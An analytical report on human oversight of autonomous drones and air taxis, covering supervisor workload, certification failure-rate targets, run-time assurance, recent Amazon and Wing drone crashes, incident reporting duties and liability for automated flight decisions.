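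In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) tested how operators handled sudden airspace closures that forced several delivery drones to change route at once. With automated support, operators responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported a lower workload. But they almost always avoided the closed area without it too, so the support mainly saved time and effort. Because of the pandemic, participants gave spoken instructions to a researcher at the controls, so the response times may not carry over to normal work.

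Operators can look for such overloads before they happen. A subgroup of NASA's working group plans to model when people need to intervene and to run the scenarios thousands of times, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*. The simulations will be much more informative if they include storms and network failures that affect the whole fleet.

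### Alerts, explanations, practice and help from colleagues

If the 20 aircraft sent half as many requests, the average wait would fall from 4 minutes to 1. If the supervisor instead halved the time spent on each request, from two minutes to one, the wait would fall to 30 seconds, but the supervisor might miss more bad proposals. Reducing the number of requests is therefore the safer improvement.

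Designers can remove requests that never change the outcome. They should be more careful about removing alerts, since Monk and colleagues found that pilots did best at the tasks that had alerts. Pilots in the study wanted more distinctive sounds for simultaneous conflicts and a display that switches automatically to the aircraft in trouble. A signal that the conflict is over would also help, because pilots with several aircraft switched to the others in the meantime and took longer to send the first one back on course.

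Explanations help most when they contain something the supervisor can check. "Nearest suitable pad" only repeats the proposal, whereas "Nearest pad, 4 minutes away, status last updated 12 minutes ago" would give the supervisor a reason to find out whether the pad has closed. A person watching many machines can't read a long explanation from each one. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two shorter aids for operators returning from an interruption: a quick replay of recent events and a timeline with the important ones marked.

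Real failures are rare, so supervisors can practice on deliberate ones. A supervisor watching three air taxis at a time, each making back-to-back 20-minute flights, would oversee 72 flights in an eight-hour shift. If the software made one dangerous proposal per 10,000 flights, that supervisor would see one about every 139 shifts. An operator could insert bad proposals into simulator sessions far more often and record how many each supervisor caught.

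The Wing experiment gives some support for such practice, since most of the pilots who missed the first weather change caught the next one. But the second change came later the same day and at the same point in the session, so they may have learned when to look. Training should vary the type of failure and its timing.

If two supervisors with 20 aircraft each shared a single queue of requests, the average wait would fall from 4 minutes to 1.6, because neither would be idle while the other had a backlog. This assumes that either can take over any aircraft without a briefing. If each request took a minute longer because the supervisor didn't know the flight, requests would arrive as fast as the two could answer them, and the queue would grow without limit.

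*Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* reports a NASA experiment in which operators handed over aircraft more often when more things went wrong and when they had a tool for doing so. So operators will use handovers under pressure, but this doesn't prove that handovers make flights safer. Handovers also help little in a storm, when colleagues are busy with their own backlogs.

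### Is an imperfect check worth having?

Defenders of human confirmation can accept all of this and still argue that a supervisor who catches half of the bad proposals is better than no supervisor. Even the Wing pilots who reacted late to the weather would have stopped some launches that software without weather data would have allowed.

Experiments seldom test directly whether supervisors notice and correct a machine's mistakes. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets significantly better when software acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed it, than when they worked by hand. This shows that automation helped the people, but researchers would also have to run the software alone to find out whether human supervision improved its results.

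Whether a supervisor's check is worthwhile depends on how many good proposals it blocks as well as how many bad ones. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is bad, and a supervisor catches half of the bad ones but also refuses 1% of the good ones. In 2,000 proposals, the supervisor would stop one bad proposal and about 20 good ones. Ignoring any harm from the delay, the check is worthwhile only if the average bad proposal would do more than 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

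That condition is easy to meet for the release of a parcel, because a needless refusal only sends a box of cookies back to the shop, while a bad release could injure a child. It is much harder to meet for an urgent collision manoeuvre, because refusing a good manoeuvre could itself cause a collision. For a diversion, the difficulty depends on the remaining charge. Refusing a good pad delays the passengers if the air taxi has plenty of charge, but could put them in the water if it has only a minute to spare. Imperfect supervision is therefore most useful for decisions that a supervisor can safely refuse.

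The reply also fails if operators relax other safeguards because a supervisor is watching. If an operator accepts less reliable software on the assumption that supervisors will catch 90% of dangerous proposals, but they catch only 50%, five times as many will get through as the operator planned. Safety calculations should therefore use the catch rate that supervisors achieve in tests with deliberately bad proposals, while overseeing as many aircraft as they will at work.

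## Can a machine's choices be shown to be safe enough?

Supervisors catch only some of a machine's mistakes, so the machine has to make very few dangerous ones. Aviation has an established method for deciding how few, but engineers developed it for parts that break. It works much less well for software that chooses where to land.

### How often may something fail?

For each system on an aircraft, safety engineers list what could go wrong and how much harm it would do. US and European guidance for large airliners then sets a limit for each level of harm:

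| Effect of the failure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major: a clear loss of safety margin, perhaps some injuries | Once in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few people may die or be badly hurt | Once in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion |

The last figure comes from old accident statistics. When regulators chose it, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowed rate equally among them. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to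 each kind of catastrophic failure separately, not to the whole aircraft.

In Europe, the same figure applies to any air taxi that carries paying passengers or flies over a built-up area, regardless of how few seats it has. EASA set this out in SC-VTOL, its special condition for small aircraft that take off vertically. US targets vary more by aircraft. The FAA wrote criteria for the first air taxis model by model, drawing on its rules for small aeroplanes, under which catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". A guidance document, Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E, gives the numbers. In a light aeroplane with one piston engine, each catastrophic failure may occur no more than once in a million hours. For a turbine or twin-engine aeroplane, the limit is one in 10 million up to 6,000 pounds and one in 100 million above that. Only commuter aeroplanes have to meet one in a billion. On this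 scale, an aircraft of Joby's size would fall at one in 10 million or one in 100 million, though the FAA can require more of a particular model.

The FAA sets lower targets for small aircraft because owners fly without safety equipment if a requirement makes it too expensive. A similar argument led to Emergency Autoland's lower reliability standard. But the gap between the US and European targets is large. Suppose a fleet of air taxis flies a million hours a year, and each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly as likely as the target allows. The fleet would lose one aircraft every ten years under the European target, and between one and ten a year under the US small-aeroplane figures. Most failures on a real aircraft are rarer than the target allows, so these figures are upper limits.

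A parcel drone has nobody on board, so the harm from a crash depends on who is underneath. If one crash in 1,000 would kill somebody, a drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours kills somebody about once in 10 million hours. Operators can lower that rate by flying over fewer people or by fitting better motors.

The method also relies on the crew. Neogi and colleagues explain that designers must make dangerous failures visible to the crew and analysts must describe how they expect the crew to respond. Those expectations proved badly wrong in the 737 MAX crashes, and regulators then asked two standards committees to examine this part of the analysis. The industry still has no agreed way to check such assumptions. Analysts can at least draw on decades of experience with pilots in cockpits, but a designer who relies on the supervisor of three air taxis to contain a failure has no such history and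 would need new experiments.

These rates don't apply to software as they do to a motor, because a program doesn't wear out. Engineers give software an assurance level instead. At level A, the strictest, their tests must show, among other things, that each condition in every decision affects the outcome as intended. Such testing is good evidence that a program meets its requirements, but it won't reveal a requirement that is wrong or missing.

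### Three billion hours

An obvious alternative is to fly the aircraft for a long time and count the accidents. Suppose a system fails at random, once every M hours on average. The chance that it gets through T hours without a failure is:

> e^(−T/M)

To be 95% confident that failures are at least M hours apart, testers need a T so long that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. That gives:

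> T = M × ln(20) ≈ 3 × M

So testers need about three times the target interval with no failures at all. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 times the interval. For a fleet of 500 air taxis that each fly 2,000 hours a year, or a million hours between them, the result looks like this:

| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 30 years |
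| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 300 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,000 years |

Even the shortest of these periods is longer than most aircraft designs stay unchanged. A software update can also introduce new faults, so hours flown with the old version count for less afterwards, and strictly speaking the count should restart from zero. Testing is far better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. Two catastrophic failures in the first 100,000 hours would be enough to show that a system misses a target of one per 10 million hours.

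Engineers avoid impractically long tests by testing parts separately and combining the results. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers can establish that with 300,000 hours on a bench. If the failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, a rate that would take 30 billion hours to establish by testing the pair directly. But the calculation depends on independence, and two computers that run the same faulty program will fail together.

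Simulation can cheaply supply billions of flight hours and is good for finding combinations of known problems, such as a gust during a motor failure. It provides much weaker evidence about problems nobody put into the simulator.

### A working system that chooses badly

Suppose a headwind drains the air taxi's battery over Tampa Bay until it can no longer reach a pad. The software selects the largest flat, open area within range, a car park where people are setting up a market, and lands there without error. Nothing has broken, and a backup computer running the same program would have chosen the same car park. Carmakers call this problem the safety of the intended functionality and have a separate standard for it, ISO 21448, because methods for dealing with broken parts don't cover it.

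A test of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon, came close to such a case. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the company wanted to see how the drone would handle an unexpected landing after a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew a second drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and landed on the cart. After coming to rest, it rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical failure or malfunction.

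The unplanned climb at the end is hard to call a choice. The descent was a sensible way to avoid the second drone, but it didn't account for the obstacle. A person with a downward camera might have refused to descend, but finding another way out before the second drone got too close would have been hard in the last seconds of the encounter. The NTSB blamed the drone's failure to keep clear of the obstacle. It also listed the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings, which is an awkward label for a manoeuvre that the software started.

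Bad choices are harder to specify than breakdowns. A requirement such as "the motor must keep turning" is easy to test. To test "land only where nobody is standing," engineers must first define which situations it covers, such as a market trader under an awning, or a child behind a van or about to run out from a doorway. The rule may even be wrong if the only open ground has two people at its edge and the alternative is the water. Engineers base the test on the requirement, so they won't test for anything they left out of it.

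The rate of bad choices also depends on the surroundings. A motor fails about as often over one suburb as over another, but software that doesn't recognise cranes is almost harmless in a suburb with no construction and dangerous in one full of building sites. An operator that moves to a new city may therefore need new evidence that its software is safe, even if the software hasn't changed.

Learned components make both problems worse. Engineers can't check a trained network line by line, so testers have to rely on examples. If a network labels camera images "clear" or "occupied", testers may want to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly says "clear" less than once in a million occupied sites. By the same arithmetic as in flight testing, they need about 3 million images of occupied sites without an error. The images must also resemble what the aircraft will meet and be independent of each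 other. Ten thousand frames from one pass over a car park are closer to one example than to ten thousand. This is much of why EASA keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions for now.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

If engineers can't prove that a complex function always chooses well, they can try to limit what it is able to do. ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes how in its standard F3269, on run-time assurance. Suppose learned software on the parcel drone chooses a path from camera images, and the drone has permission to fly only inside a certain corridor:

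1. The complex function, here the learned software, sends a command to follow a path.
2. The monitor compares the drone's position, speed and battery charge with fixed limits, using sensor data that engineers have checked separately. It doesn't assess whether the path is a good one, only whether the drone is about to break a limit.
3. If it is, the switch disconnects the complex function.
4. The fallback takes over. It might stop the drone and hover, then fly to a landing site that the operator has already inspected.
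5. Depending on the design, the complex function regains control once the drone is well inside its limits, or stays disconnected until someone has examined it.

Engineers then need to prove only the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a high standard, and all three can be simple. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has the same structure, with the pilot in place of the complex function.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the drone still has room to stop. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, and a half-second delay in detecting the problem and switching adds 10. The monitor must therefore act at least 60 metres before the edge of the corridor.

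Suppose the learned software produces an unsafe output once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe output in 1,000. Then:

> 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

One unsafe output gets past the monitor every 10 million hours. If every such output were catastrophic, the drone or air taxi would barely meet the FAA's guidance for a small twin-engine aeroplane and would miss the European target for air taxis by a factor of 100.

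The great advantage is that both figures can be tested without flying 30 million hours, which is not feasible. To show the first, the operator needs 30,000 flight hours without an unsafe output. To show the second, engineers can feed the monitor about 3,000 deliberately unsafe commands and check that it catches all of them.

The result holds only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the software's mistakes and the fallback always works. Small departures from either condition matter a great deal:

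| Assumption | One harmful case in |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, and a fallback that always works | 10 million hours |
| 1% of unsafe outputs come from a bad sensor that the monitor also uses | About 910,000 hours |
| The fallback fails once in 100 uses | About 910,000 hours |

In the second row, the monitor receives the same false data as the software, so it detects no fault. A monitor that read the same faulty sensor as MCAS would not have detected the failure. In the third row, the monitor works, but the fallback is the weakest part of the design. "Stop and land" may work nearly every time for a drone over farmland, but an air taxi with two dead motors has no fallback that good.

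Needless activations also add risk. If the monitor triggers by mistake once in 1,000 hours, and one fallback landing in 10,000 ends in disaster, false alarms alone cause one disaster in 10 million hours, the same rate as the disasters the monitor fails to prevent.

Run-time assurance is also limited by what a simple monitor can check. Such a monitor can easily check height, distance and battery charge, but not whether a car park is occupied, because recognising people in an image takes much the same learned software as the function being monitored. Run-time assurance can therefore stop the air taxi from leaving its corridor or using up its reserve, but it can do little to stop it from landing in a car park where a market is being held.

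A human supervisor is far worse than a simple automatic monitor at checking measurable limits. If the person catches half of the unsafe outputs, one gets through every 20,000 hours instead of every 10 million. But a person with a camera view may notice stalls and awnings even when every automatic check has passed. Human confirmation helps most with hazards that a simple monitor can't measure, provided the person has time to look.

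### Millions of deliveries

Delivery drones now fly enough to provide some evidence about their safety. Zipline has made more than 2.7 million deliveries and flown 135 million autonomous miles, according to a joint announcement by Uber and Zipline. Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal* (2026) reported that Wing had passed 1 million deliveries by August. Amazon told reporters in November that it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages this year and was flying nearly 6,000 a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

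In its announcement, Zipline calculates that cars covering the 135 million miles its drones have flown would have more than 600 crashes and at least two deaths. It does not report how many crashes its drones have had, so the two crash records cannot be compared. Even a record with no deaths would not prove the drones safer than cars, because if driving that far causes two deaths on average, drones exactly as deadly per mile would still have about a 14% chance of causing none. At an assumed 60 miles an hour, 135 million miles is about 2.25 million flight hours. With no deaths in that time, one could be 95% confident only that deaths are rarer than one in 750,000 hours.

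At least two Amazon drones crashed during US deliveries in 2026, one in Texas and one in Michigan. If Amazon made 500,000 deliveries in that period, with ten minutes in the air for each, its drones crashed roughly once every 250,000 deliveries, or once every 42,000 flight hours. The true rate is probably higher. According to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, operators have to report an accident only if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, so a drone that falls into an empty field may never be counted.

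Uber and Zipline are aiming for a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029. At Amazon's estimated rate of one crash in 250,000 deliveries, that would mean four crashes a day.

### The MK30 crashes in testing

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at Amazon's test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, attributes the crashes to false readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures height. A software update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. As the first drone came in to land, its software registered a landing and cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. The second drone did the same at 183 feet. The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an "improper altitude indication" that resulted from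 the update, with no mention of rain.

The two crashes were not independent failures. Every drone with the update had the same weakness, and the weather reached them at about the same time. Besides lidar, the previous model had two metal switches underneath that were pressed in on touchdown, and its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. With both switches still extended, the software would have rejected a false lidar reading. Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. It called it irresponsible to suggest that they would have prevented the crashes, and said it had found other ways to reproduce their function. It has since added more sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash.

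Nobody could have saved either drone once its propellers stopped, since a fall from 217 feet takes about four seconds. Requiring a person to confirm the shutdown first could have worked, because a drone that has landed can safely leave its motors on for a few seconds while someone looks at the camera image. But after several thousand correct landings, a person would probably approve the next one without looking, while a second height sensor makes the same check every time. There was enough time in the four minutes between the crashes to tell the second drone to stay in the air, but it would eventually have had to land with the same software.

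### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Their batteries caught fire, but nobody was injured. According to the NTSB's factual record of the first collision, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, including at about 6:58 that morning. Builders put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. It reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route crossed the area at about 200 feet. The first drone took off at 9:47 and hit the crane at 9:49.

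The record doesn't give a probable cause. CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* reported that Amazon's own review found no fault with the drones or the technology behind them, but that the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Amazon's finding may well be right in the narrow sense that no part failed. The drone followed its planned route, which assumed that the airspace at 200 feet would stay as clear as it was at 7 a.m. Amazon says that its detect and avoid system lets drones "independently monitor airspace and make real-time safety decisions", as Greenawalt (2026) puts it in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, but the system didn't keep either drone away from a large stationary object.

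Asking a person to confirm the first flight would have changed nothing unless that person had newer information than the 6:58 scan. The second drone hit the crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The first had reached it in less than two minutes, so if the second took a similar route, it was still on the ground for about seven minutes after the first disappeared. A supervisor who stopped all launches as soon as a drone disappeared would have prevented the second crash, even without knowing about the crane. Software could apply the same rule, with a person deciding when it is safe to resume.

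### Cables and buildings

The next accidents also involved obstacles. In November 2025 an MK30 hit a cable in Waco, Texas, causing minor damage. The NTSB decided not to investigate, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. In February 2026 another MK30 struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, weeks after deliveries began there. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that the drone was in vertical flight at the time. A resident who filmed it thought it was moving slowly towards the building, according to Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. If the resident was right, somebody watching the drone's camera might have had time to order it away, but without a published cause, it isn't clear that the drone would have responded.

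The crash that has drawn the most attention this year happened on 20 November in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. An MK30 was climbing away after a delivery to a garden when it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and fell onto a neighbour's garage, Mint reported. Nobody was hurt. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

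Human confirmation was more likely to prevent this accident than most of the others. A hovering drone can wait a few seconds before it climbs, and the customer, Jim Brennan, saw that it was under a wire before it hit, but he had no way to stop it. WXYZ reported that a pilot monitors these flights. To see the wire, that pilot would have needed an upward-facing camera sharp enough to show a thin cable. The head of Airspace Link, a company that coordinates drone traffic, told the station that some low-altitude locations aren't mapped well enough and that drones probably need to detect more for themselves. A sensor that could show the cable to a pilot could also be used to stop the climb automatically, and this would work on all 6,000 flights a day.

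On 1 March 2026 a Wing drone returning from a delivery crashed and caught fire in Kemah, Texas, with a power line as the suspected cause, according to Yanko Design's *Wing's Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026). Nobody was hurt. A return flight has no natural point to ask for approval, so confirmation would have helped only if a person or a sensor had noticed the line first. Wing relies partly on limiting the harm in an accident. Its larger drone weighs at most 24.3 pounds, against about 78 pounds for an empty Amazon MK30, so at the same speed it hits with less than a third of the energy. The drone also lowers parcels on a tether from about 23 feet, which keeps it above most of the people, pets and garden furniture that its software might fail to recognise.

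## Review after the event, and who is responsible

After the crashes at its Oregon test range, Amazon gave the MK30 more ways to confirm its height, and after the crane collisions in Arizona it added visual inspections. These changes could protect only later flights. The emergency tier depends on this kind of later review. Nobody checks the aircraft's decision in time to help the people on board, so people study it afterwards to improve how future aircraft respond.

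A review can find faults and lead engineers to rewrite the software, or regulators to narrow its operational domain. It can also establish who should pay for the damage, and it can deter misuse. For example, an operator's drones might keep reporting low batteries beside a patch of closed airspace and taking the short way across it. One such flight looks like an emergency, but forty in a month would suggest that the operator is using low batteries as an excuse for a shortcut. Software can't be deterred, so the review has to deter the managers who set its battery limits.

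Review after the event can't undo an injury, so it should replace confirmation only where waiting for a person would probably do more harm than letting the machine act. That is true of a drone about to hit a helicopter, but usually not of one about to release a parcel, which can hover for ten seconds while someone looks at the camera image. An air taxi with a draining battery and five minutes left in which it can turn back should wait for its supervisor at first, and act without confirmation only if the five minutes are nearly over and no supervisor has answered.

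Finding a fault also doesn't help unless someone acts on it in time. Nine days after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the FAA ordered new instructions in the 737 MAX flight manual for handling a faulty sensor. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and four months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed.

### What a workable review needs

The recording has to show what information the software had, as well as where the aircraft went. For a forced landing by the air taxi, that means the software version, the sensor readings, including the one that triggered the landing, and the landing sites the software considered and how it ranked them. The recording should also include the state of the data link and what the supervisor saw, heard and did. Without a copy of the supervisor's screen, reviewers can't tell whether the supervisor ignored a warning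 or never got one.

A practical definition of an emergency activation would be any departure from the accepted plan that the aircraft makes, without confirmation, to avoid danger. The definition shouldn't depend on damage, so it would include landings that end well, but it would also include many small evasive turns. If one delivery in 1,000 involves such a turn, an operator flying 6,000 deliveries a day would have about 2,200 cases a year. Reviewers could examine every diversion and unplanned landing, and a random sample of the turns.

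The operator usually understands its aircraft best and should do the first analysis, but somebody with nothing at stake should check it. A company has an obvious motive to find no fault with technology it has already bought or built. Amazon reviewed the crane collisions and cleared its own technology. AOPA, an association of American private pilots, declined to speculate about the cause but told the FAA that the accident raised questions about drones' collision avoidance technology.

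The review needs more than one deadline. Somebody has to decide within minutes whether to stop launching, because the two crashes in Oregon were four minutes apart and the two in Arizona about nine. A written finding can take weeks, but the first report to the regulator should come much sooner, because an operator with 6,000 flights a day makes another 60,000 in ten days, all possibly with the same fault.

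Reviewers should judge an aircraft's decision by the information available at the time, not by its outcome. An air taxi that lands on a pad because one motor sensor failed has followed its rules if they allow it to act on a single sensor. Many such landings, however, would be a reason to fit a second sensor.

When the machine should have acted but didn't, there is no activation to review. Unless the flight ended in a crash, reviewers have to search the records of apparently normal flights for such failures, such as flights that landed with less charge than the required reserve or passed too close to another aircraft. Without that search, they will see only false activations and keep asking designers to make the trigger less sensitive, which makes missed emergencies more likely.

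People who trigger an emergency system in good faith need some protection too. Cirrus, a maker of small aircraft, introduced a parachute for the whole plane in 1998 and credits it with saving 270 lives since 2002, The Air Current reported. Some of the pilots who used the parachute could conceivably have landed by hand, and other pilots judged them for using it. A pilot who expects to be judged may wait too long to deploy it.

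Finally, both managers and the regulator need the power to suspend a function that keeps going wrong. A manager can act fastest, but may be under pressure to keep flying. During a suspension, the operator will usually have to ground the aircraft or keep it out of the conditions that caused the trouble. If an operator switched off a faulty emergency landing function and kept its air taxis flying, the next one with a failing battery would have no plan for an emergency landing.

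### What operators must report now

Existing reporting duties provide some of this. The US duties in the table below come from *Safety event reporting* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online copy of the federal regulations, and from the FAA's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Reporting* and *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*. The EU duties come from Regulation 376/2014.

| Rules | What people must report | Deadline |
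|---|---|---|
| US, small drones | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | 10 calendar days |
| US, aircraft more generally | Accidents, and listed incidents such as a flight control malfunction, a crew member too ill to work, an in-flight fire or a mid-air collision | Immediately, with a full report within 10 days of an accident |
| EU | Occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety | 72 hours |
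| Part 108 proposal | Unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, failure of an automated data service, more than $500 of damage | None in the FAA's summary |

The EU also requires an organisation that identifies a safety risk to send the authority any preliminary results of its follow-up within 30 days, and normally the final results within three months. Many small drones are exempt unless the event kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft.

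The events that operators must report under current US rules mostly involve malfunction or harm. A landing like the one near Denver isn't reportable merely because software carried it out. An accident notification includes the pilot in command's name, the weather and the damage, but it has no item for decisions made by software.

Part 108 would improve on this for drones. Operators would have to report every unplanned landing, even harmless ones. According to the FAA's fact sheet, they would also record each flight's path, altitudes and assigned staff. Manufacturers would document design changes, and data service companies would document software revisions, so investigators could tell which version was in use.

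The fact sheet doesn't list near misses or needless evasive turns among the events to report. It also doesn't mention recording the options the software rejected or what was on the coordinator's screen. With only the listed records, a reviewer could identify the coordinator on duty but couldn't tell what that person had a chance to notice. The final rule, due by 7 December according to AVweb, could require these reports and records.

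The US also runs a voluntary scheme that waives certain penalties for pilots, controllers and others who report unsafe incidents within 10 days, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. Supervisors of self-flying aircraft should have the same protection, because they are the only people who can describe the bad proposals they nearly approved. Similarly, US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, because people speak more freely to an investigator who isn't deciding whether they will lose their job or savings.

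### Responsibility for a task and accountability for an outcome

Anna Dietrich, the certification consultant, told The Air Current that responsibility for performing a task is different from accountability, which only a person or an organisation can hold. Near Denver, Autoland performed the landing, but the pilots would have been accountable for a crash. An operator that gives a task to software therefore still has to decide who is accountable for the result.

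Traditionally, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight. Reliable Robotics plans to keep that arrangement when its pilots move to the ground, partly because the rest of aviation is already set up for it. Controllers, passengers and courts know whom to ask, and a pilot who will have to explain a decision has good reason to make it carefully. But Brandon Suarez, a vice president at the company, asks what information and capability a person needs before others can hold them accountable. A remote pilot may have both with a working link and a few minutes to think, but has neither when the link fails. The pilot can then fairly be held responsible only for the plan they approved beforehand.

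Part 108 would instead make the operating company primarily responsible, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a corporate responsibility model. This suits the decisions that companies make, such as how many drones each coordinator watches, how much wind the fleet may fly in, and whether to stop flying after a crash.

*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the proposed staffing limit in two ways. In one passage, companies must not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can manage safely, in emergencies as well as normal flight, while another passage bans coordinators from managing too many. If the final rule puts the duty on coordinators, one who accepts 20 drones because a manager insists would be the one breaking it. The duty should fall on the company, which sets the number and can hire more people.

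The manufacturer chose the sensors, the method of ranking landing places and the warnings in the manual, perhaps years before the flight. A supervisor can't correct a mistake in those choices in the last minute. Nilsson notes that under the proposal, manufacturers would keep some responsibility for the safety of drones already in service. Amazon designs and flies the MK30, so it can't blame a supplier for the design. An air taxi company that buys its aircraft could spend years arguing with the manufacturer over whether a bad sensor or bad maintenance caused a crash.

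More than one party can be accountable for the same accident. If an air taxi lands in a car park where people are setting up a market, the manufacturer should answer for software that doesn't recognise stalls. The operating company should answer for listing the car park as a landing site without checking when people use it. The supervisor should answer only if they had enough information and time to send the aircraft elsewhere.

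### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU product liability directive will soon make it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers. It makes them liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it explicitly covers software and AI, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Someone injured by an air taxi would have to prove that the aircraft or its software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that an engineer was careless.

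Proving even that much about flight software is difficult. The directive therefore gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or its link to the damage, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes. A defect is presumed, for example, when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce. Detailed flight records could help an innocent manufacturer defend itself, so it has a reason to keep them.

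Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A recent correction to the text settled that date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones. For example, a drone sold in 2025 might come under the new rules after a major software update in 2027.

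Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported in June that many member states were not progressing with national laws to implement the directive. The delay could hurt claimants, because people generally cannot bring a claim against a private company under a directive until their state has written it into national law.

The hardest legal question for autonomous flight is what "defective" means. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is easy to apply to a sensor that gives wrong readings in rain, but much harder to apply to software that worked as designed and chose the second-best field to land in. Passengers who have been told that a human is supervising the flight may also be entitled to expect more than that human can do. The directive covers products, so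 a claim that the operator gave one supervisor too many aircraft would have to rely on other law.

### The moral crumple zone

Liability law determines who pays, but the public may blame somebody else. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

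Elish's aviation example is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American headlines focused on the pilots.

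Certification can also shift blame onto the pilot. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misidentified her, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but she had no part in designing the software or disabling the safety features.

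Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The article is also more about public perception than legal liability, and it includes a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the error, and months of inquiry had already traced it to the manufacturer when the story became public. A prompt and credible technical review can therefore protect operators if it comes out before public opinion has settled.

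The Denver pilots only partly fit Elish's idea. They chose to leave Autoland on, so investigators could fairly ask them why. But The Air Current judged that they would almost certainly have been faulted for a bad outcome, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. The flight manual described Autoland only in outline, and it is unclear whether any operator had formal training for it. The pilots' company stressed their authority and didn't question the system's design. If the King Air had hit a vehicle on the runway because Autoland can't go around, much of the blame would have belonged to whoever left that limit out of the manual.

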